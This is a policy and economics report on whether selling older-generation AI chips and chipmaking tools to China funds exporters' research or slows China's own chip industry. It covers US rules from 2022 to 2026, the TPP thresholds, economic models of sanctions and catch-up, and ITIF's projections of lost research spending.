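# Selling or Withholding Older Chip Technology: Effects on Exporting Firms and on China's Own Chip Industry

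## What counts as an older chip, and what has been allowed

Semiconductor export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain chips, or the machines that make them, to buyers abroad. The United States has tightened its controls on China in several rounds since 2018, and the Netherlands and Japan, which build much of the world's chipmaking equipment, have adopted similar ones. Much of the dispute is over technology that the exporting countries have already surpassed. Supporters of selling it say that the income pays for the exporters' research, and that Chinese customers with access to good foreign products have less reason to develop their own. Opponents say that China will build its own industry anyway, and that the sales strengthen the country in the meantime.

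### Chips, factories and tools

One company usually designs an advanced chip, another manufactures it, and others supply the machines, or tools, used to make it. Nvidia, the American firm whose products dominate AI computing, designs chips but owns no factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, using tools from a small group of mostly American, Dutch and Japanese companies. Foreign chips sold in China compete with Chinese firms' chips, whereas foreign tools help those firms make chips, so an argument for selling one may be an argument against selling the other.

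Engineers label each generation of chip manufacturing by its process node, a number in nanometres such as 28 or 7. The number once matched the size of a feature on the chip but is now mainly a name. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area. Mature chips are those made at 28 nanometres or larger, and cars, appliances and industrial equipment use many of them.

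Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, while newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose much shorter wavelength draws finer lines in a single pass. A factory with only DUV machines can still make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times, but at higher cost and with more defects. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds EUV machines, and they cost over $100 million each, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). China's leading chipmaker, the partly state-owned SMIC, was due to receive its first EUV machine in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. SMIC now makes processors for Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, without EUV.

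An AI accelerator is a chip built for training AI models and for running them afterwards (inference). Nvidia's H20 and H200 are accelerators, as are the chips in Huawei's Ascend series. Accelerators perform many multiplications in parallel and sit idle when data arrives too slowly, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection, right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. AI Frontiers reported that most of the HBM in Huawei's accelerators came from abroad in 2025, either bought or smuggled. A Chinese company with a competent processor design and plenty of customers can therefore still be short of chips because it lacks memory or factory capacity.

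### Three meanings of "older"

In export policy, older-generation technology is at least one product generation behind the best the exporter sells elsewhere. In practice, people use "older" to mean three rather different things.

The H200 belongs to an earlier generation of Nvidia chips, the Hopper family. It was among the most powerful accelerators on the market in 2024, before Nvidia released the Blackwell family. Chinese buyers get the same product that American data centres bought, but later.

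The H20 is a deliberately weakened Hopper chip, so its underlying design is no older than that of the H200. Nvidia introduced it for the Chinese market in late 2023, in response to tighter US rules. According to *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, Nvidia cut the chip's raw computing power so far that it is poorly suited to training large models, but gave it strong memory, which makes it very good at inference. Its computing power is years behind, while its memory is close to current. Nvidia had made smaller cuts to two predecessors, the A800 and H800, which were near-copies of its A100 and H100 with slower connections to other chips.

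A mature node is an older manufacturing process, but it can be used to make new chips, such as a car brake controller designed this year for a 40-nanometre production line. The US left Chinese access to the tools for less advanced chips open while it tightened controls on advanced ones. AI Frontiers argues that the growth in Chinese production of less advanced chips discouraged Western firms from investing.

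Evidence about sales of one older product does not transfer easily to another. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the H200 marginally ahead of Huawei's Ascend 910C in computing performance and memory. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's computing performance, which puts it well behind the Huawei chip. A Chinese firm that prefers the H20 to the Huawei chip must be choosing it for its memory, its software or its availability. The H200 offers the same customer a stronger product, while mature chips and tools are sold to different customers.

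### How US rules measure a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the official formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, so the formula doubles the count. The term b is the length of the numbers in bits. Most accelerators can work at several bit lengths, running faster on shorter numbers, and the highest resulting TPP is the one that counts. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The same calculation for the H20 gives about 2,370.

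In October 2022 the US government required a licence for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips totalling at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept their computing power but had connection speeds below the threshold. A year later the government extended the requirement to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, whatever its connection speed. It also added a measure called performance density, TPP divided by the area of the silicon, to cover smaller chips with a lot of computing power for their size. For chips of middling density, the controls start at a TPP of 2,400, just above the H20's 2,370.

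TPP does not count memory, which made a chip like the H20 possible. Since 2024 the United States has also restricted sales of HBM as a separate component, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this restriction does not cover memory already packaged with a processor. An accelerator that passes the processor test can therefore be exported to China with a kind of memory that a Chinese chipmaker could not lawfully buy separately.

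### Sliding scale and fixed threshold

A sliding-scale policy keeps the buyer a set distance behind, so companies may sell better products as technology advances. A fixed-threshold policy bars everything above a set performance level, however old the product becomes. American controls had followed some form of sliding scale, with roots in the Cold War. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser to President Biden, called instead for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identifies the speech as a significant policy shift. The October 2022 controls followed within weeks. Rhodium Group calls the resulting approach "freeze-in-place".

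A fixed threshold grows stricter every year without anyone amending it. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre chips and found that performance on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, or grew about 62% a year. Suppose a government fixes its limit at the performance of today's best chip, scored as 100. At that growth rate, the best chip on the open market would reach about 162 after one year, 264 after two, 428 after three and 1,130 after five. By year five, the permitted chip would have less than a tenth of the best chip's performance. Under a sliding scale with a two-year lag, a buyer in year five could have the chip from year three, at 428, and would remain about 2.6 times behind for as long as progress kept its pace.

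The actual gaps have been about this large. Nvidia's most powerful chip in the study, the B300, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. A buyer with enough money can make up some of the difference by buying more of the weaker chips. Per dollar, the B300 provided 5.16 times the TPP of the H20 and 2.57 times that of the H200. Moving from the H20 to the H200, both of which have been permitted, therefore doubled the TPP a Chinese buyer could get per dollar.

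A sliding scale also needs a reference point. In the simple version, it is the exporter's own best product. In Rhodium Group's reading, the Trump administration argued in 2025 for using Chinese progress instead, so that US firms would be free to sell better chips as Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers improved. The limit on exports would rise at different speeds under the two versions. Tying it to Chinese progress also gives Beijing another reason to support domestic chipmakers, because each advance they make pushes Washington to relax its rules.

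### What Washington has permitted since 2022

The United States limits chip exports by performance and also restricts sales to named buyers. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and it added Huawei in May 2019. The October 2022 rule set the general limits on chips, and the October 2023 revision tightened them. The revision also covered more types of chipmaking tool and extended the licence requirement for these tools to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*).

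The US government restricted the H20 by letter, not by published regulation. The letter, sent to Nvidia on 9 April 2025, required a licence for that chip and for others of equivalent performance. In July, after its chief executive Jensen Huang had met President Trump, Nvidia said it had been assured that licences would be granted. Rhodium Group points out that officials then described the ban for the first time as leverage with Beijing. A company that based its research budget on such sales would have had to plan for both the ban and its reversal within four months.

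The H200 decision had a firmer legal basis. On 8 December 2025 Trump said the United States would allow sales of the H200 and of the MI325X, a comparable accelerator from Nvidia's rival AMD, in exchange for 25% of the proceeds. That announcement led to a regulation in January 2026 (JD Supra). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued it as *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The regulation replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

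An exporter must certify, among other things, that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. The total computing performance it ships to China and Macau in a given product is also capped at half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States in that product, counted from launch to the date of the application. If American buyers had taken a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. As Americans move on to newer chips, the allowance for the old one stops growing. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its allowance is zero. In effect, exporters can use the case-by-case route for earlier generations but not for new weakened versions.

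The government collects the 25% payment as an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The payment does not appear in the export rule, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a tariff increase on chips with the same performance thresholds accompanied the rule. The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, and shipments from anywhere else still face a presumption of refusal. Chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States first, where an independent laboratory tests samples from each shipment and customs can charge the tariff.

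Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in a bureau press release, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That reasoning supports a sliding scale, but the regulation sets another fixed threshold, higher than the last. The threshold of 21,000 does not rise as products improve, and the regulation admits only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it. Unless the government changes the rule again, the gap will widen from 3.54 times, as it did before.

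The rule of November 2026 restricts rented computing. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced chips in data centres outside China without importing any. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. About 760 H200s reach that figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments. Chinese firms limited to buying older chips at home can therefore no longer count on renting better ones abroad.

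| Date | Measure | Effect on what China could buy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips with TPP of 4,800 or more and connections of 600 GB/s or more; limits on some chipmaking tools | Ended sales of the A100 and H100; left room for the A800 and H800 | Del Sozzo and colleagues; CSIS |
| October 2023 | Tighter performance limits; more tools and countries covered | Ended sales of the A800 and H800; left room for the H20 | Del Sozzo and colleagues; Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
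| 9 April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia requiring a licence for the H20 | Halted H20 sales | Rhodium Group |
| July 2025 | Assurances to Nvidia that licences would follow | Reopened the way for H20 sales | Rhodium Group |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump's announcement on the H200 and MI325X | Promised access to an earlier generation, for a 25% payment | JD Supra |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s | Allowed licensed sales up to half of US volume, after testing in the United States | Bureau of Industry and Security |
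| 19 November 2026 | Licence for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Restricted remote use; existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence | Morrison Foerster |

US approval has not led to large sales. A US official told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing requires its own import licences and has admitted only limited numbers. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before it stopped shipping them (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Its next forecast excluded data-centre revenue from China.

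### The two disputed claims

One claim is that sales of older technology fund the exporters' research. Designing a new accelerator or machine costs a great deal before the company sells any, while further sales of an existing product bring in cash at little extra development cost. Chinese purchases of older products therefore help pay for new ones if the company spends part of that cash on research it would not otherwise have done. A firm that already has more money than good projects would just earn a larger profit.

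Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, was the most prominent advocate of keeping the Chinese market. In an interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), he said that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supports denying advanced AI technology to the Chinese military but argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) that cutting American firms off from the whole market damages both national security and the economy. Trump gave broader reasons for the H200 decision. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him on jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, none of which depends on research spending.

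By contrast, a CSIS study of 30 semiconductor companies found no substantial evidence that the controls had hindered innovation. It cites the boom in AI chips as one likely reason, so the result may reflect strong demand from other customers more than the value of Chinese revenue in a slump.

The other claim is that sales weaken China's incentive to build its own chips. On this view, a Chinese AI company that can buy Nvidia products will keep writing its programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software system, and Huawei will lose the orders and practical feedback it needs to improve. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in 2025 that the aim was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". Conversely, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) presents Chinese advances under the controls as rational market responses to them. But its examples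 are an efficient AI model from DeepSeek and a Huawei phone, and neither shows that allowing sales of older accelerators would have reduced Chinese investment in making accelerators.

Rhodium Group makes the fullest case against these sales. It accepts that Nvidia's software advantage would win buyers in the short run, but argues that Chinese firms have learned from three years of controls to hedge against the next ban, and that the state has its own security reasons for steering them to domestic suppliers. Partial access would then supply useful computing power during the transition to domestic chips without stopping it. Sullivan, the former adviser, objected instead that America was giving away its advantage, which could be true of AI computing even if the sales did slow Huawei down. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes his remark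 on the H200 approval, "This decision is nuts," before defending a looser policy.

Whether imported chips take sales from Chinese chipmakers depends on whether those chipmakers are limited by demand or by supply. If Huawei could sell more chips if it had more buyers, an imported H200 takes a sale from it. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, it loses nothing, at least until its factories catch up. Chipmaking tools have a different effect because they increase supply. Toolmakers such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can argue, as Nvidia does, that controls only speed up their Chinese competitors. But their machines would also help SMIC make more processors for Huawei, and Rhodium Group observes that Nvidia, as Huawei's competitor, would want the controls on those machines to stay.

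## What economic theory predicts

Sales of older products bring an exporter cash now and may also change what it expects to earn in China later. Economic theory treats cash and expected earnings as separate influences on research spending. How much the sales help depends on which matters more to the company.

### How sales pay for research

A company that is short of money can spend on research only what it earns. If it loses its Chinese customers, its profits fall, it cancels projects, and its next product comes out later or performs worse. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), an economic model from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), relies on this link between current revenue and research. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink Global Markets US Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) describes a matching effect in China, where chipmakers gain scale and can then cut prices while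 still having more to invest in their next generation of chips.

Earning another billion dollars from last year's chip does not lead a company to invest more if it already has enough money for every project it considers worthwhile, because the extra revenue changes neither what a project will cost nor what it will bring in. A smaller firm in a slump that cannot borrow cheaply might spend the billion on engineers.

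Expected sales matter even to a rich company, because designing a chip costs about the same whether the market is small or large. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites extensive evidence that research spending depends on the size of the market a company can sell to. It warns that switching export controls on and off gives China some access to advanced chips while depriving American companies of a steady incentive to invest.

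Access to the Chinese market adds to Nvidia's incentive to develop a new chip only if Nvidia expects to sell that chip there eventually. Under a sliding-scale policy with a two-year lag, Nvidia could expect to sell today's new design in China two years after its release elsewhere, so Chinese demand would add to the expected return on developing it. Under a fixed threshold, the new design would never qualify for sale, so H200 sales would bring in cash but give Nvidia no extra reason to develop the chip's successors.

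A sale can be profitable for the exporter but bad for its country. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer*, studied joint ventures between American multinationals and Chinese partners. Each multinational weighed the risk to its own profits but ignored the harm to other American firms as Chinese companies learned the technology. In a simulation described in *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China* (2025), closing off joint ventures from 1999 slowed China's catch-up and raised American innovation and welfare. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, find that tariffs involve a trade-off, because limiting the spread of technology to China also somewhat reduces American innovation.

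The joint-venture result depends on knowledge leaking, and a finished accelerator reveals much less about how to make one than a shared factory does. Chipmaking tools probably fall in between. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues (2026) think it likely that chip designers and suppliers spread knowledge across borders by working with chip factories, but they note that companies can choose to withhold it.

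### What a ban gives Chinese chipmakers and what it takes away

Induced innovation is research a firm does because an input has become scarce or costly. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips will pay more for domestic ones, rewrite its software to run on them, and tolerate early faults. A chipmaker that expects such customers has more to gain from research. An export ban also works like a prohibitive tariff, reserving the Chinese market for local firms at no cost to the Chinese treasury.

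Extra orders then give the chipmaker more practice. As a factory's cumulative output grows, its costs fall and fewer of its chips are defective, an effect called learning by doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unit cost falls by 20% each time a firm's cumulative output doubles. A firm that has made one million chips and makes another million a year will reach four million after three years, and its unit cost will be 64% of what it was. If imports take half its sales over those years, it will reach only 2.5 million, and its unit cost will be about 74% of what it was.

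A ban on finished chips encourages Chinese chipmakers to develop substitutes, but a ban on tools or components, such as lithography machines or HBM, hinders them because they need these inputs to make the substitutes. A ban on finished chips may also reduce the pressure to improve, since customers without alternatives will accept a mediocre product. But competition can also discourage research if the local firm is so far behind that it sees no chance of winning customers.

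Banning finished chips while selling chipmaking tools helps Chinese chipmakers the most, because it gives them both a protected market and the means to supply it. Selling the chips while banning the tools holds them back the most, but it supplies computing power to China's AI companies in the meantime.

### Why older products are a special case

For now, Huawei is more likely to sell accelerators to customers who can manage with a three-year-old Nvidia chip than to those who need the world's best. Banning only the newest chips therefore leaves demand that Chinese firms cannot meet for some years, whereas banning older ones opens up sales they could make now. Imports of older chips may thus take away the orders through which Chinese firms would learn.

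Falling prices also make it hard for latecomers to compete. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) examines two decades of data on foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Prices at a given process node fall quickly after launch while the cost of building capacity stays about the same, so latecomers spend roughly what the pioneer did but sell at much lower prices. TSMC is the only large foundry with consistently positive operating margins. An exporter that has already recovered its development costs can push prices down further for a Chinese entrant by discounting an old product.

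The effect on Chinese chipmakers should be strongest when the permitted American product is slightly better than the best Chinese one. A much worse product takes few sales from them, and a much better one serves partly different customers, though it can still win orders from the rest. If Washington tied its export limit to Chinese progress, it would keep American products in closest competition with Chinese ones. A limit based on the age of the American product would do this only by chance.

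### Can the buyer find another supplier?

Japan restricted exports of certain chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, and Korean firms found new suppliers. The episode inspired Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, to model how such a sanction can backfire. A leading supplier sells to two manufacturers, while two weaker suppliers could enter the market if they improved their technology. Switching pays for a manufacturer if

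Π/(1 − β) − R_U − R_D > 0

Here Π is the manufacturer's yearly profit when it uses the substitute, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on next year's profit relative to this year's. R_U is what the new supplier must spend to improve its product, and R_D is what the manufacturer must spend to adapt. If β is 0.9, a yearly profit of 10 is worth 100 in total, so the substitute is viable if R_U and R_D total less than 100.

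Before any sanction, the leader keeps weaker suppliers out because it has the better product and can beat any offer they make. A manufacturer that threatens to leave therefore gets a lower price and stays. During a sanction, the leader cannot make a counter-offer. A viable substitute enters, charges enough to recover part of its investment, and stays in the market after the sanction ends. The leader loses all its profit from the sanctioned manufacturer and some from the other, which now also has an alternative. A longer sanction can hurt the leader more, because it gives weaker entrants time to recover their costs.

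The result reverses if the suppliers collude. If the leader shares profits with the potential entrants, or its government pays other governments to join the sanction, the sanctioned manufacturer loses all its profit while the sanction lasts. Park considers private collusion unlikely in chips. It is hard to imagine for accelerators, since Huawei will not join Nvidia in keeping chips from China. Chipmaking tools are closer to the collusive case because the main alternatives to American machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments have adopted similar controls. China's own toolmakers, however, remain outside any such arrangement.

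Two simplifications affect how well the argument applies in practice. The leader has no production costs in the model, so it already serves every willing buyer and cannot make up lost sales elsewhere. Nvidia would lose less because it has customers waiting in other countries. Park concedes in a footnote that, in practice, the leader's better technology and lower costs would eventually drive the substitutes out again. Economies of scale work in the other direction, because they make entry harder when the leader can compete for every order, but a ban makes entry easier by reserving some orders for the entrants.

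If the leading firm is allowed to sell older products, it can keep competing, though with a weaker product. Manufacturers in the model compare prices after adjusting for how productive each input is, so an old chip can still keep a rival out if its price is low enough. But a low price leaves little profit to spend on research, so there is a conflict between the two arguments for selling older chips, that it discourages substitutes and that it funds the exporter's research.

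### The reward for catching up

A Chinese chipmaker also has to decide whether the next step is worth its cost. Miao models that decision for foundries, which nearly always advance one process node at a time. More than 90% of the upgrades in the data were single steps. A firm chooses its research effort by the rule

effort = √(β × gain ÷ cost) − 1

or makes no effort if the result is negative. The gain is how much more the firm would be worth after a successful upgrade, the cost is the price of a unit of research, and β is again the weight on the future. If β × gain is four times the cost, effort is 1. If the two are equal, the firm does nothing. Followers have an advantage, because they can learn from the leader and pay only 22% of its unit research cost.

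The CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises chip factories, bars companies that take the money from expanding in China. Miao's simulation of this restriction starts in 2024, with TSMC and Samsung at 3 nanometres and SMIC two generations behind at 7. In each period trade may break down, after which customers can buy only from factories in their own region. If TSMC and Samsung have no factories in China, SMIC then has the Chinese market to itself. With a 20% chance of a breakdown, the restriction raises SMIC's gain from moving to 5 nanometres by 113%.

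The restriction still slows SMIC if it also cuts SMIC off from enough knowledge. SMIC's effort would fall only if its unit research cost rose by a factor of more than 2.13, from 22% of the leader's to above about 47%. If a breakdown is certain, that cost would have to at least triple to stop SMIC's advance. If a breakdown is unlikely, SMIC makes little progress even with its access to knowledge intact, because it has little to gain from a protected market that it will probably never have.

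Bans on older chips and on older tools affect different parts of the effort rule. A ban on competing chips raises the gain from effort, as a trade breakdown that is certain to happen does in the model. A ban on tools raises the cost of effort, and people in the industry told Miao that better equipment is essential for reaching smaller nodes. By this reasoning, American policy has raised both the gain and the cost, and theory alone does not determine which has risen more.

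Miao leaves out learning by doing, partly because companies keep their defect rates secret. Including it would probably increase SMIC's gains from a protected market. Miao also assumes that a firm three generations behind gives up on advanced chips. That fits commercial foundries but fits SMIC less well, because the Chinese state might pay for a fourth or fifth attempt that no private investor would fund.

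### Partial restrictions and American incomes

Even if restrictions slow Chinese chipmakers, they may leave Americans worse off. *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) calls any policy that lowers foreign productivity "sabotage" and any policy that raises it "technology transfer". By these definitions, selling older chipmaking tools is technology transfer and withholding them is sabotage.

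Mild sabotage makes imports more expensive without moving production to the United States. In the basic model, the change in the log of American real income is roughly −log z × ε, where z is the factor by which foreign costs rise and ε is the share of spending affected. If foreign costs rise by 10% for imports that make up 0.5% of spending, real income falls by about 0.05%. If sabotage is severe enough to make foreign producers uncompetitive, production moves to the United States, American wages rise relative to foreign ones, and all other imports become cheaper. The United States gains overall if it can make the affected goods nearly as cheaply as foreigners did before the sabotage.

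In a fuller model calibrated to semiconductors, in which the United States imports 57% of its chips, intermediate levels of sabotage lower American real income, while comprehensive sabotage and large technology transfers both raise it. The gains from sabotage are smaller when trade responds more strongly to relative costs. Selling older tools while blocking newer ones looks like an intermediate level of sabotage, which produces the worst outcome in this model.

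But "foreign" in the model means the whole world outside the United States. Liu and colleagues put China's share of the global semiconductor market at 22%, so a restriction on China alone might move production to Taiwan or South Korea instead of Arizona. The model also assumes perfect competition, in which companies make no profits, so it cannot be used to test whether Chinese revenue pays for American research. It leaves out learning by doing and Chinese retaliation, and it measures income, not the technological lead that officials say they want to protect.

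### A worked example

How many sales Chinese chipmakers lose to imports depends on whether their industry has spare capacity or already sells everything it can make.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese customers want to spend $40 billion a year on accelerators and that domestic chipmakers spend 20% of their revenue on research. An American exporter offers $15 billion of older chips, which buyers prefer to domestic ones. Prices stay the same.

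Domestic revenue is the smaller of domestic capacity (K) and the market minus imports (M − I). The table shows three levels of capacity, in billions of dollars a year.

| Domestic capacity | Domestic revenue without imports | Domestic revenue with imports | Domestic R&D without imports | Domestic R&D with imports | Unmet demand without imports | Unmet demand with imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
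| 40 or more | 40 | 25 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 25 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 5 |

When domestic firms can supply the whole market, $15 billion of imported computing equipment reduces their revenue by $15 billion and their research spending by $3 billion. When they can make only $30 billion worth, the first $10 billion of imports goes to customers they could not have served, so they lose $5 billion in sales and $1 billion in research spending. When they can make only $20 billion worth, they lose no sales or research spending and learn as much as they would have under a ban, while China's AI companies get $15 billion of extra equipment.

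The middle row also shows that imports can turn a supply-limited industry into a demand-limited one. As capacity grows from $20 billion to $30 billion, imports that previously did domestic firms no harm begin to reduce their orders.

Price changes would complicate the last row. In a shortage, domestic firms might charge 25% more and earn $25 billion from the same chips. Imports would then bring their revenue back to $20 billion and cut their research by $1 billion, even if the firms sold as many chips as before. Imports might also discourage these firms from building new factories, but that would change little if a lack of tools is what limits their output.

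The exporter takes in $15 billion and keeps $11.25 billion after paying 25% to the US government, the rate that applies to the H200. If it spent 20% of that on research, it would add $2.25 billion to its research budget, though a company with plenty of cash might add nothing. The gain could also disappear if the exporter's own supply is limited, because it could have sold each chip it sends to China elsewhere.

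Selling chipmaking tools to China changes the capacity figure in the table. If foreign machines raise domestic capacity from $20 billion to $30 billion, Chinese chipmakers' revenue rises by $10 billion without chip imports and by $5 billion with them. China's toolmakers may lose orders to these machines, just as its chipmakers lose sales to imported chips in the table.

### When the state can refuse

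Now suppose that Beijing, rather than the buyers, decides how many foreign chips to import, and admits only enough to cover what domestic firms cannot supply. It lets in all $15 billion when domestic capacity is $20 billion, $10 billion when capacity is $30 billion, and none once capacity reaches $40 billion. In every row of the table, Chinese chipmakers then earn the same revenue as they would under an American ban, so the exporter's sales do not slow them at all.

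Beijing might go further and refuse chips that its own industry cannot replace. With domestic capacity at $20 billion, this would leave $20 billion of demand unmet and bring domestic chipmakers no extra sales at first. Refusing them could still be worthwhile if it made AI companies move their software to Huawei's systems sooner, or convinced domestic chipmakers that they would keep the home market.

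*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains why a government might accept that loss. In the model, governments first set policies for their own companies. A dominant country then makes demands on foreign companies and threatens to cut off an important input if they refuse. Companies comply if complying costs them less than losing the input would. The dominant country's power over a company is therefore the difference between what the company earns with the input and what it could earn without it.

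In the basic version, the dominant country demands so much that a company in the target country ends up no better off than if it had used only domestic inputs. Using the foreign input also keeps the domestic one small, when it would work better if more companies used it. The target government's best response is to bar the foreign input completely and subsidise the domestic one. The subsidy is ξ/(1 + ξ) of the price, where ξ measures how strongly wider use raises productivity. If ξ is 0.25, the subsidy is 20%. Companies would not choose this on their own, because each ignores the benefit its purchases bring to other users.

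Clayton and colleagues apply the basic model mainly to financial services, where a payment system becomes more useful as more people join. Accelerator software works similarly, since each programmer who writes for CUDA makes Nvidia's chips more useful to the next. The model's extreme result, a complete ban on the foreign input, depends on the dominant country taking all the gains from trade. In the general version, governments reduce reliance on the foreign input but don't necessarily give it up. A small reduction may be enough, because the dominant country's power falls steeply once a modest alternative exists. Clayton and colleagues note that controlling 85% of an input gives much less leverage than controlling 95%.

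Beijing's reasons to refuse imports therefore depend partly on how Washington behaves. The dominant country in the model can do better by committing to limit its coercion, because other governments then have less reason to build alternatives. American officials did the opposite in 2025, when they described the H20 ban as leverage. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese firms increased their research after a 2007 American rule. It suggests that this process can reinforce itself, because the new research weakens American leverage, which gives both countries more reason to separate. Older chips will keep Chinese buyers from switching only if those buyers and their government believe that the supply will last, and they have little reason to believe this when an official can withdraw a licence by letter.

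## Projected losses and exporters' accounts

Sales to China can pay for a meaningful amount of American research only if they are large compared with what exporters already earn and spend. Analysts have projected how much research would be lost without those sales. Readers can check these projections against exporters' accounts, which report research budgets and often revenue from China.

### ITIF's projection

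ITIF's model starts from the chip market of 2024. Chinese customers bought $151.3 billion of chips that year, 24% of world sales, and US firms supplied 50.7% of them. The US industry spent 17.7% of its revenue on research, a ratio known as R&D intensity. If US firms lost all their Chinese sales, the loss in billions of dollars would be:

Revenue: 151.3 × 0.507 = 76.7

Research: 76.7 × 0.177 = 13.6

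The industry's research budget would fall by 24%, from $56.2 billion to $42.7 billion. ITIF acknowledges that this scenario is hypothetical and that the actual controls are much narrower, so it also models three smaller losses (amounts in billions of dollars).

| Scenario | Chinese revenue lost | US revenue lost | US research lost | Chinese firms' gain in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoupling | 100% | 76.7 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
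| Half decoupling | 50% | 38.4 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Quarter decoupling | 25% | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Entity List | 10% | 7.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

A ban on older products would probably fall nearer the bottom of the table. The 25% scenario represents a ban on some kinds of chip, and the Entity List scenario represents a ban on sales to particular Chinese companies. The research lost in these two scenarios equals 2% to 6% of the industry's budget. However, the scenario percentages represent stages of tightening, not particular products. A ban on one popular older chip could cost more than the 25% scenario, as Nvidia found in 2025.

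### Does research follow revenue?

ITIF assumes that companies keep spending the same share of their revenue on research after losing the Chinese market. It calls this assumption conservative, saying that the share usually falls when revenue does. At several large chip companies, however, the share has recently risen as revenue fell. Micron's annual reports show that its revenue halved from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion in its 2023 fiscal year, while its research spending stayed at $3.1 billion. Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, raised research spending by 8% in the same year, although its revenue fell 19%.

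Both companies could expect their slump to end, so dismissing engineers and trying to rehire them two years later would have been a poor way to save money. A company that expected never to sell in China again might cut more deeply, and these cases therefore do not rule out ITIF's result for a permanent ban. But they make it unlikely that a company would cut research in the first year by 17.7 cents for each dollar of lost sales, as in the model.

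Firms also differ widely from the industry average. Nvidia's revenue grew by $85.4 billion in its 2026 fiscal year and its research spending by about $5.6 billion, or 6.5 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Even if the extra revenue caused all of the extra research spending, the effect was little more than a third of what one would expect from the average.

### Who would pick up the lost sales?

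ITIF estimated who would gain from decoupling by removing US firms from each product market and dividing their lost sales among other countries' firms according to existing world market shares. In logic chips, the category that includes processors, US firms would lose $26.3 billion and Chinese firms would gain $3.8 billion, about 14% of that. Across all products, Chinese firms would gain 12% of the lost sales and South Korean firms 27%.

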